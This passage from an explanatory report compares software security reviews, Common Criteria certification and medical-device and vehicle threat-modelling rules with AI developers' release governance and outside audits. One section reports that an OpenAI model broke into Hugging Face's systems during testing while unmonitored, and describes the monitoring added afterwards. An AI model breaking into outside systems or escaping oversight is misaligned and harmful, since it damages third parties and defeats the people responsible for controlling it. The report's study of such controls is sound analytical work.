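Microsoft had already adapted the SDL for such products. *The Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner, 2010) explains that the version for fast-moving teams sorted requirements by how often a team had to meet them instead of by phase. Teams met the most critical requirements in every sprint, a cycle of work that usually lasts a few weeks. They met some requirements only once and put the rest in a "bucket" of tasks to cover over time. The photo company might run its code scanner in every sprint, name a security contact once, and test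 the image processor with malformed files every few months.

The gate also came to rely more on software. Microsoft began with tools that found flaws, and by 2010 the SDL also required tools to record each team's compliance and help the advisers. According to Lipner, the company went from updating the SDL every six months to once a year largely to leave time to develop these tools.

For its online services, Microsoft now turns each requirement into a task, and both a security manager and a privacy manager verify that the team has completed it. Microsoft's *Learn how security and privacy reviews support secure deployment* describes this as a final check on new builds. The tasks include verifying that encryption is used and that a new service is connected to round-the-clock attack monitoring. Another task is to verify that the team has resolved any security exceptions found in testing, which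 on paper is stricter than letting the team carry them over to the next release.

A list of tasks works well for frequent releases because managers can check a small change quickly. It is less suited to the broader judgment Lipner and Howard wanted from the FSR. Fifty small changes to the photo site could each pass but together make it easier to attack, unless somebody regularly reviewed the whole design.

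### Commercial pressure

A company can have a formal security process for two decades and still put other priorities ahead of security. In 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary, through Microsoft's online email service. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, investigated and published its report in April 2024.

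The hackers had obtained a 2016 cryptographic key that let them forge proof of being signed in. Microsoft should have retired the key, but it had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after a replacement caused a major outage. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but it also worked for government agencies' email because developers had wrongly assumed that a shared software library checked which kind of account a key belonged to. Hernan and colleagues had warned in 2006 about this sort of threat, in which one part of a system violates an assumption made in another.

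The board blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It concluded that the company had given security investment and rigorous risk management too low a priority and had drifted from the principle in Gates's 2002 message. It recommended that Microsoft's leaders consider delaying new cloud features until they had made substantial security improvements.

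Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. Microsoft had announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, before the report came out, and expanded it in May 2024. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told employees to "do security" whenever it conflicted with another priority, and the company tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security progress.

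The board was investigating an intrusion, so its report is not a test of the FSR. A review before release might have caught the missing check on keys, but Microsoft decided to stop replacing old keys when the service was already running. The case is more relevant to escalation, because the outcome of a dispute that goes to executives depends on what they value. Microsoft's leaders had to restate in 2024 a priority that Gates had set in 2002.

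### Who decides at AI developers

OpenAI's reviewers are the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group approves the threat model for each tracked category of risk. Before a release, it receives a Capabilities Report with the test results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If so, it also assesses a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, and the residual risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose other conditions or stronger safeguards.

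The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk. OpenAI states that its leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. A committee of the board can review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

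Anthropic has an executive for this work, called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under an earlier version of its policy, this officer and the chief executive made the final decision on whether a model had reached a threshold and how to release it. Under that version, Anthropic also planned a process for staff to report violations to the officer anonymously. Since February 2026, the company has used its Risk Reports to publish its reasons for going ahead. According to GovAI, decisions that rest partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists, also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust helps choose the board and has no financial stake in Anthropic.

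Google uses safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches a critical capability level, its developers must prepare a safety case, and an internal governance body must judge the case adequate before the model's general release. Google says the bodies that review its response to such models include councils on safety and responsibility within Google DeepMind and a compliance council for Google as a whole. In September 2025, Google extended the safety case requirement to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

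| | Microsoft's FSR in 2012 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Security adviser | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who assess the model | Staff who write the safety case |
| Who decides | Adviser; executives if there is a dispute | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the earlier policy | Internal governance body |
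| Who can block | Adviser, until executives decide | Board, by reversing the decision | Board and Trust, if the case rests partly on marginal risk | The same governance body |
| Record of exceptions | Logged, for correction in the next release | Group's decision and reasoning documented | Reasons for going ahead given in Risk Reports | Argument set out in the safety case |
| When a threshold is reached | Team must fix flaws above the bug bar | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Stronger safeguards, some of them only recommended to the whole industry | Safety case before general release |

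These three developers have described their procedures in more detail than most. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found that it is generally unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0 percent, while Anthropic scored 75 percent. Seven of the twelve scored 0 percent for involving internal auditors. These scores measure what companies have put in writing, so a company with good unwritten habits would score badly, and one that ignores its own policy could score well.

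### A standard written after the model

The FSR compared a product with requirements that existed before the review began. AI developers also set their capability thresholds in advance, but they leave more open about what must happen once a model reaches one. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its advisory group judges whether they do. The April 2025 framework specified no standard for the Critical level. It required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had written one, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

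When OpenAI could not rule out in August 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level, it paused only the work that did not meet its new security controls, rather than halting all development. The company could argue that a full halt was not yet required because it had not confirmed that Astra was at Critical. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the model as the company's first at the Critical level and described the safeguards such a model requires. Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the phased release began two days later and that OpenAI presented Astra as better than Anthropic's most advanced models.

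A Microsoft team that wrote its own bug bar during the FSR would have defeated the bar's purpose, because it could have set the bar just low enough for its product to pass. OpenAI had a better excuse for writing its standard late, since it is hard to specify safeguards for an ability that no model has yet shown. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. Its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reports that later in September the company held back another model, GPT-6.1, over security worries. OpenAI is evidently willing to delay a release. But outsiders can't rely on a standard to check whether safeguards are sufficient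 if the developer wrote it with the finished model in front of it and a release date approaching.

### Reviewers and exceptions

Executives made the final decision at Microsoft, as they do at OpenAI, and the two processes differ mainly in what happens when reviewers disagree with the people who want to release. If Microsoft's adviser refused to approve a product, it could not be released until someone senior took responsibility for overruling the adviser. OpenAI's leadership can go ahead with a release without waiting for the advisory group's view. However, OpenAI's framework explicitly lets its board reverse the decision, while the FSR guidance mentions no authority above the executives.

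Outside organisations contribute evidence at OpenAI but don't approve releases. The Astra system card includes alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Under OpenAI's framework, the advisory group may also ask independent experts for opinions, which it considers among other things. Google's governance body has more formal power because it must approve a model before general release, but its members work for the company that wants to release the model.

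The AI companies publish more about their decisions than Microsoft did about its exceptions. OpenAI documents its advisory group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards because a competitor has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, it must acknowledge this publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. GovAI points out that Anthropic can state in a Risk Report that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high and still go ahead.

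These records lack the FSR's deadline. A Microsoft team that passed with exceptions was supposed to correct them in the next release. OpenAI's leadership can accept a residual risk without setting a date for reducing it, and a developer can explain the same unsolved problem in a Risk Report every few months. The reason is partly technical, since a developer may not know how to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks by any date. It could still set a deadline for something within its control, such as repeating a test or adding a filter.

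### Harm before release

A release gate also assumes that the product can do little damage before it is released. An unfinished version of the photo site on a developer's computer endangers hardly anyone. But in 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the model and before anyone had to decide whether to release it.

OpenAI's framework already covered agents used only inside the company if they were a substantial advance in capability. But according to Constantin, the company's monitoring was not running on the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. This resembles a team at Microsoft wrongly deciding that its product is not subject to the SDL. The software team, however, can settle the question by checking whether its product handles personal data or connects to a network, whereas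 OpenAI had to estimate its model's abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how the company responded by strengthening security and monitoring during development. The new monitoring samples every token and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High in cybersecurity.

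## What does independent certification against a written threat model check?

Under Common Criteria, an international standard in use since about 1999, an outside laboratory checks whether a product meets written security claims based on a threat model. This gives customers an outside opinion, which the internal reviews at Microsoft, OpenAI and Google can't provide. But the laboratory doesn't check whether a particular customer faces other threats. Buyers have misread certificates for that reason, and laboratories have missed serious flaws in products they examined. In late 2026 six AI companies agreed to hire outside auditors, but nobody has written comparable claims for AI models.

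### From a threat to a test

Suppose the photo company needs a router to connect its servers to the internet. Buyers of routers all have similar worries, so vendors, laboratories and governments wrote them down together in the collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices. A protection profile sets out security requirements for a type of product. It begins with a security problem definition, which has three parts:

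- Threats, such as an attacker who guesses an administrator's password.
- Organisational policies, which are rules the buyer imposes whatever the threats. This profile has one, that the device must show a warning banner before anyone logs in.
- Assumptions about the surroundings. The owner keeps the device in a secure place, for example, and its administrators are trustworthy.

The profile next lists security objectives, which divide responsibility for security between the product and its surroundings, so the assumption about a secure place becomes the owner's duty to provide one. It then lists requirements, mostly taken from the standard's catalogue. Functional requirements describe what the product must do, and assurance requirements describe what evidence the vendor must supply and what the laboratory must examine.

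In version 2.2e of the profile, from 2020, the password threat leads to a test in these steps:

1. The threat is that someone exploits a weak administrator password to take control of the device.
2. Many profiles would now state an objective, such as making guessing impractical. This one goes directly from the threat to the requirements.
3. One functional requirement is that the device counts failed remote logins and, after a set number, locks the administrator out. Another lets the owner set a minimum password length.
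4. The vendor of a particular router writes a security target, which applies the profile to that one product and fills in the blanks. It might allow a limit of 3 to 10 attempts and a lockout of 15 minutes.
5. The laboratory's evaluator sets the limit to 3, enters three wrong passwords and then the right one, which the router must refuse. The evaluator tries the right password again just before the 15 minutes are up, when it should fail, and just after, when it should work.

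*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes three roles in certification. The vendor produces the security target and the evidence. A private laboratory checks the evidence against the target and does its own testing. An overseer, usually a national scheme that also issues the certificate, keeps the laboratories consistent.

A reader can trace each test to a threat and spot any threat without a test. Few of the threat models in the student experiments would have allowed that. But the router might have a second login page, for phones, where the programmer forgot to add the counter. An evaluator who tried only the main page would pass the router, so the laboratory also has to search for vulnerabilities.

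### How hard the laboratory looks

Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, and a higher level means more scrutiny of the same claims. At EAL1 the laboratory mainly tests the product's functions, and at EAL7 the vendor must support the design with mathematical proof. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, gave the example of a program that reliably paints the screen red, which could earn EAL4 and still be useless to a buyer who needs a black screen.

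The level also determines how strong an attacker the product has to withstand. Version 3.1 of the evaluation method has the laboratory score each attack it finds on five factors and add them up:

attack potential = time + expertise + inside knowledge + access + equipment

Suppose the forgotten login page takes an expert (6 points) up to a month (4) to exploit, with easy access (1), public information (0) and ordinary equipment (0). The total is 11, which counts as "enhanced-basic" (10 to 13) rather than "basic" (up to 9). A router at EAL2 or EAL3 only has to withstand basic attacks, so it could pass with this flaw, but it would fail at EAL4.

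The total depends on what attackers can do at the time. If an AI model lets an untrained person carry out the same attack in a day, the total drops from 11 to 1. The router then fails at any level, even though nobody has changed it since the laboratory passed it.

### Windows 2000 and its assumptions

Microsoft obtained EAL4 for Windows 2000 in October 2002, after three years of work and millions of dollars, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002). The laboratory evaluated it against the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and requires protection only against accidental or casual attempts to get in. The profile also covers only networks under a single management, as TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) pointed out. Shapiro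 told buyers this meant they shouldn't connect the system to the internet, use email on it, or install software from anyone they didn't completely trust. Code Red had infected Windows 2000 machines over the internet in 2001, the year before the certification.

Shapiro acknowledged that this was the most complete operating system profile available, but he exaggerated when he wrote that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all. In a discussion of the award on a cryptography mailing list, a contributor named jim posted a definition of EAL4 that includes analysis of part of the implementation and an independent search for vulnerabilities. In *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jarvis (2004) complained that people often overstate what an assurance level means. He added that protection profiles were optional and had not caught on as their designers expected.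 The second point is a weak defence of the system, because without a profile each vendor chooses its own claims, and buyers must read each security target to compare products.

The certificate also applied to an exact version, which Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* identifies as Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one numbered patch. Installing the next security update would have made a customer's computer safer, but the computer would no longer have matched the certified version.

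The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the American scheme in *Information Assurance* (2006). It found benefits for national security systems, but the scheme's managers had no measurements to show that evaluation improved products, according to Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006). Evaluations took so long that the approved list often lacked the products agencies needed. Sometimes it had only older versions, as LinuxSecurity's *GAO security accreditation program a tough sell* reported. atsec (2006), a laboratory that sells evaluations, replied that its own work already dealt with some of these problems. Shapiro, less hostile by then, told Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that the scheme was sound and had some benefit but was not cost-effective.

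### Flaws that laboratories missed

The Windows certificate excluded the attacks that mattered most. Makers of security chips can't give that explanation, because the chips exist to protect secret keys.

An RSA key, a common kind of key for digital signatures, is secure only if nobody can work out the two large prime numbers behind it. The primes should be random. Infineon, a German chip maker, had a software library that instead built them by a formula, which Svenda (2025), in *Lessons Learnt from blackbox analysis*, gives as:

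prime = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

Only k and a vary from prime to prime, while M stays the same for all keys of similar length. "Mod M" means the remainder after division by M. If M were 30, an ordinary large prime could leave any of eight remainders, but a prime built by the formula could leave only four (1, 17, 19 or 23). The real M is the product of over a hundred small primes, and the formula allows only a tiny fraction of the possible remainders. According to Svenda, finding the primes behind a 2,048-bit key takes one processor about 140 years, but an attacker can divide the work among thousands of rented machines. For a random key, it would take one processor over 6 quadrillion years.

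The flaw, called ROCA, became public in 2017. It affected one to two billion chips, including those in the identity cards of several European countries. Anyone could recognise a weak key without opening the chip, because the product of two such primes also leaves a power of 65537 as its remainder:

(prime₁ × prime₂) mod M = 65537ᵃ⁺ᵇ mod M

Here a and b are the exponents used for the two primes. The product of the primes is part of the public key, so outsiders could have noticed the pattern by examining many keys. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) linked the flaw directly to 16 certificates and found 119 more that referred to those.

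EUCLEAK, a second flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library, went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. One calculation took slightly different amounts of time depending on secret numbers, so an attacker with physical access to the chip and measuring equipment could recover the key. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some products that Germany's security agency had certified needed new certificates because they met the criteria only with updated software.

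Eighty evaluations are less reassuring if the laboratories all looked in the same places or relied on an earlier certificate for the same component. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened here. Janovsky and colleagues note that laboratories often keep their steps, tools and results confidential, and that the same laboratory usually carries out a product's later evaluations.

Shared components also make it hard to find out who is affected. In June 2017 an Austrian health service warned European governments about ROCA, but the warning listed only two card products and not the chip maker. Estonia's identity cards contained a different certified chip with the same faulty library. The Estonian government learned of the danger only in early September, shortly before elections in which people could vote online with those cards.

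### What thousands of certificates show

Janovsky and colleagues supplied some of the measurements that GAO had found missing. They wrote software to read the documents for 5,356 certificates and match the certified products to the US National Vulnerability Database. They found at least one known vulnerability for 362 of the certificates, or about 7 percent. The true share is probably higher, because makers of smart cards rarely report flaws to that database. About 59 percent of the vulnerabilities became public after the certification date. The most common kinds, such as failing to check input, were similar to those in open-source software.

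Assurance level had almost no correlation with the number of vulnerabilities (−0.02, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that one quantity always falls as the other rises). Average severity, measured by CVSS scores, tended to be lower at higher assurance levels (−0.28) and when the laboratory searched more deeply for vulnerabilities (−0.34). These two correlations are weak to moderate by usual standards, although Janovsky and colleagues call them strong. They could also arise because vendors seek high levels for simpler products, and raters often disagree on CVSS scores. The results fit the view that evaluation prevents some of the worst flaws, but they don't prove it.

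The documents also show how vendors can narrow what a laboratory checks. One company had a network camera certified on the assumption that "Attackers have no chance to connect any malicious devices" to its local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network connection, which an intruder would try first. Among 25 updates to existing certificates, Janovsky and colleagues found several in which the writers dismissed a vulnerability as outside the evaluated part of the product. The reasons were in confidential reports. In another case, a vendor took three years to fix three flaws that were public before the product was certified.

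Vendors also pay the laboratories, which gives a laboratory a reason to pass a product that should fail. A national scheme can limit this by withdrawing its approval of a careless laboratory. Janovsky and colleagues show that the incentive exists, but not how often it has changed a result.

### Narrower profiles and the European scheme

Governments have responded by giving vendors and laboratories less freedom. A collaborative profile includes the tests, as with the router's lockout, so two laboratories should do much the same work. The US scheme now accepts products only if they conform to an approved profile. Since 2014, the countries that recognise one another's certificates have recognised evaluations against collaborative profiles, and other evaluations only up to EAL2. A vendor can no longer get worldwide recognition for an EAL4 certificate based on claims it chose itself.

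The 2022 edition of the standard supports this approach. It has a separate part on how to write prescribed evaluation methods, and it formally allows profiles that map threats directly to requirements. It also lets a laboratory examine different parts of one product at different levels. Vendors may use profiles from the previous edition until the end of 2027.

The European Union's common scheme, EUCC, has applied since 27 February 2025. National schemes had one more year to finish evaluations already under way, so since February 2026 new European certificates for the products EUCC covers have had to go through it. Its two levels, "substantial" and "high", depend on how strong an attacker the laboratory considers. A certificate normally lasts no more than five years, and its holder has to watch for new vulnerabilities and analyse their effects. These requirements address ageing better than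 a certificate for one version of Windows did.

Prescribed tests make results easier to compare and repeat, but a laboratory that only follows them would miss a new flaw like ROCA. Deeper searches for vulnerabilities, like those done on smart cards, depend on the evaluators' skill, and their results are harder to compare. Vendors pay for both kinds of evaluation.

### Outside auditors for AI companies

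The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to put minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

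The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards, which the companies write themselves. In Common Criteria terms, each vendor will write its own security target without a protection profile. An auditor could then find that a company had fully met its standards, even if those standards left out a danger as obvious as the camera's network connection.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, provides a more developed example. Its staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier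 rate, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

| | Common Criteria laboratory | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to check | Vendor's security target, often based on a shared profile | Anthropic's own Risk Report; none for the study of research speed |
| Payment | From the vendor | None, but free use of Anthropic's models |
| Oversight of the evaluator | National scheme | No official body |
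| Kept from the public | Much of the laboratory's methods and results | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Result | Certificate or no certificate | Published findings, including disagreements |

METR avoided the laboratories' main conflict of interest by taking no payment, but it still depends on Anthropic for access. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. It also had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepted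 them as a condition of getting the report at all. Readers at least know roughly what is missing, which is more than they learn from a Common Criteria update that refers them to a secret analysis.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, considers METR too close to Anthropic anyway. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

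The charge of closeness is hard to reconcile with METR's published work. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The point about authority is stronger, as the cancelled check shows. A Common Criteria laboratory can withhold its approval, whereas METR can only publish its objections.

### Which profile would an AI auditor use?

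An auditor can start with the developer's own thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) did this for the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Checking a company against its own claims can therefore produce disagreement. METR published the review in November, almost four months after the date it concerned, so such findings may be out of date by the time they are published.

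Nobody can use this method to compare developers, because each can choose different threats, assumptions and tests. A shared profile would make comparison possible, but Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it is too early to talk of verification. She writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so other scientists can judge both the companies and the evaluators. METR's study of research speed was an investigation of this kind, which a laboratory working through a list of prescribed tests would have had no reason to do.

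Her objection is strongest for loss of control. It is weaker for help with biological weapons, where developers already describe the person who might seek help and use tests of laboratory troubleshooting. A group that included outside scientists could specify that person's training, the other tools available and the minimum set of tests for every auditor to use. The group would still need expert judgment to decide what score counts as dangerous, and it would need to keep some questions secret so that developers could not train their models on them.

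A shared profile might help most with the assumptions. One developer may assume that every user goes through its filters, while another assumes that a thief has the weights and has removed the refusals. Both could report low risk, but their results would mean different things. If the profile set the same assumptions for every developer, none could improve its result by assuming, as the camera's maker did, that attackers would never get in.

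## What happens when regulators require a threat model?

A router maker can choose whether to seek a Common Criteria certificate, but the maker of a connected insulin pump in the United States or a car in the European Union cannot sell a new product until a regulator has accepted its account of how it deals with possible attacks. Reviewers do send inadequate threat models back, but there seems to be no study yet of whether these rules have reduced vulnerabilities. Both sets of rules also start from a product with a known purpose, which the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models cannot do.

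### Medical devices in the United States

Since 29 March 2023, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to new applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell "cyber devices". These devices contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker might exploit. The FDA counts a USB port as an ability to connect. The section requires manufacturers to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities found after sale, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, provide updates, and supply a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components (U.S. Code, *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*).

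The FDA's guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), recommends a threat model in every application for a device with cybersecurity risks. The law doesn't mention threat models and the guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer without a threat model has to satisfy reviewers in some other way. The current version, dated 3 February 2026, replaces one from June 2025. The FDA revised it to match a new quality regulation, according to *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

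The FDA also paid for a handbook, MITRE and MDIC's *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021). MITRE is a nonprofit that does research for the US government, and MDIC is a partnership between the device industry and public agencies. The playbook grew out of training courses that Shostack led and follows his four questions. It explains data-flow diagrams, STRIDE, attack trees and other techniques without prescribing any, and using it doesn't count as compliance with the law. One of its fictional examples is an ankle monitor that patients at risk of a stroke wear at night. A phone app collects the readings over Bluetooth and sends them to a cloud service, where an algorithm analyses them for the doctor.

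For a device like this, the FDA wants a threat model that covers the whole system, from the supply chain to disposal. The manufacturer should state its assumptions. For hospitals, the FDA recommends assuming that an adversary controls the network and can alter, drop or replay messages. The camera maker that assumed attackers could not reach the local network would have trouble defending that assumption to the FDA.

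The FDA also asks for four kinds of "architecture view", each with diagrams and an explanation. The last column shows how each one applies to the ankle monitor.

| View | What it has to show | Ankle monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Global system | The device and all its internal and external connections | The monitor, the phone app, the cloud service and the doctor's access to it |
| Multi-patient harm | How the system resists or responds to an attack that could harm many patients | An intruder in the cloud service alters every patient's readings |
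| Updates and patches | The whole path from the manufacturer to the device | New software reaches the monitor through a phone the manufacturer doesn't control |
| Security use cases | Every function whose compromise could affect safety or effectiveness | Pairing the monitor with a phone; uploading readings |

FDA reviewers should be able to follow data and commands between any two parts of the system, and to trace each threat to a control and a test. The FDA asks how easily someone could exploit a weakness, not how likely an attack is, because it considers that likelihood impossible to calculate from historical data. If a tester has exploited a weakness before release, the manufacturer should expect it to become easier for attackers to exploit as the device ages.

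### How reviewers respond to gaps

PubKGroup reports that before Congress added section 524B, government inspectors found no cybersecurity checks in the FDA's checklists for incoming applications. Manufacturers now submit the most common type of application on an electronic form. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the agency puts an application on hold if the cybersecurity section lacks accurate answers or the relevant attachments.

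This first check mostly finds missing documents. According to Blue Goat Cyber, which sells help with these applications, a reviewer who later finds the content inadequate sends a deficiency letter, which stops the review clock and gives the manufacturer 180 days to respond. A typical objection is that the threat model doesn't evaluate risks from all relevant sources, according to Innolitics' *How to Avoid 14 Common FDA Cybersecurity Deficiencies*.

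The best available figures come from Blue Goat Cyber (2026), which read more than 30 deficiency letters. Reviewers objected in 30 percent of them that the manufacturer had rated likelihood instead of exploitability, and in 40 percent that documents were drafts or blank. Blue Goat Cyber's *Press kit* (2026) adds that in one letter, reviewers objected nine times that the manufacturer had given only a high-level description. These percentages cover only applications that received a letter, so they don't show how common the problems are overall. Blue Goat Cyber's *12 Reasons the FDA Rejects Medical Device Cybersecurity Submissions* also claims that each letter causes a delay of 8 to 12 weeks, but this figure deserves less weight because it appears in marketing material.

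Blank documents suggest that some manufacturers treat the threat model as paperwork. The letters can't show the more worrying case, in which a consultant writes a polished threat model after the engineers have finished the design. That document could satisfy a reviewer without having changed the device.

Manufacturers have complained about the amount of paperwork too. When the FDA consulted on a draft, Philips and the trade group AdvaMed objected that it was unclear how much documentation the agency wanted for lower-risk devices, RAPS reported. The current guidance gives the example of a device with a single USB port, which may need only one diagram for each of the first three views and a few security use cases.

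A reviewer can also reject a device because of a recently discovered threat. Under 510(k), the FDA's most common route to approval, the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one. The guidance describes software that sounds alarms at a central nursing station and carries more risk than the older product because it lacks the encryption to resist such a threat. Nurses rely on accurate alarms, so the FDA would probably refuse to call the software equivalent if the manufacturer couldn't supply adequate test data. AI developers who compare a new model with older or competing ones could likewise check it for dangers discovered since the earlier model's release.

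### Rating one attack on a car

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicles. It has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. The regulation requires a risk assessment but doesn't specify a method. Many manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard that corresponds closely to the regulation, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority. The standard's procedure for assessing risk is called threat analysis and risk assessment.

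Take the steering lock that must never engage while the car is moving. An invented analysis might run as follows:

1. **Asset.** The lock depends on messages that report the car's speed, so nobody must be able to forge them.
2. **Damage scenario.** The lock engages on a motorway and the driver can't steer.
3. **Impact.** The analyst rates the damage as severe, major, moderate or negligible for safety, money, operation and privacy. Safety is severe here, and privacy is negligible.
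4. **Threat scenario.** An attacker forges messages so that the lock registers a speed of zero.
5. **Attack path.** The attacker exploits a flaw in the entertainment system over the mobile network. From there the attacker sends a false speed and a command to lock onto the car's internal network.
6. **Feasibility.** The analyst rates how easy this path is.

*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that analysts can find attack paths by working down from a threat, as with an attack tree, or up from known weaknesses. Under the standard, they can rate an attack's feasibility by adding up points for the same five factors that Common Criteria laboratories use. More points mean a harder attack. The last column below shows the score after the manufacturer makes the lock reject any speed message without a valid cryptographic code.

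| Factor | Original design | With protected messages |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to six months: 17 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 13 | 30 |
| Feasibility | High (0 to 13) | Very low (25 or more) |
| Risk value | 5 | 2 |

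The last row comes from an example matrix in the standard. For a severe impact, the risk value rises from 2 to 5 as feasibility goes from very low to high. For a negligible impact, it stays the same at every level of feasibility, as itemis, a software company, points out. UL, a safety testing company, describes the calculation as impact multiplied by feasibility, but a matrix lets its designers choose each value, and this one never gives a severe threat the lowest score, however difficult the attack is.

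The manufacturer could have avoided the risk by fitting a mechanical lock, shared it with a supplier or insurer, or accepted it. It chose to reduce the risk, and now has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk value of 2. As with CVSS, a single judgment can change the rating. If a second analyst rated the window of opportunity only "easy", the original design's total would be 14, feasibility would drop to medium, and the risk value would be 4.

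A car has many assets and attack paths. Packt's *The fundamentals of performing an effective TARA* warns that teams often spend so long on the analysis that they have no time left to build the mitigations.

### Approving the company and the car

A manufacturer needs two separate favorable decisions from an approval authority, as itemis' *UNECE R155* explains. The Italian transport ministry's criteria, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022), give each decision its own workflow.

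The first decision is about the company's cybersecurity management system, its procedures for finding, rating and treating risks, testing vehicles, and watching for attacks on cars already on the road. A certificate lasts up to three years. An auditor might ask how the company chose which attack paths to rate, and who reopens the analysis when someone publishes a new attack.

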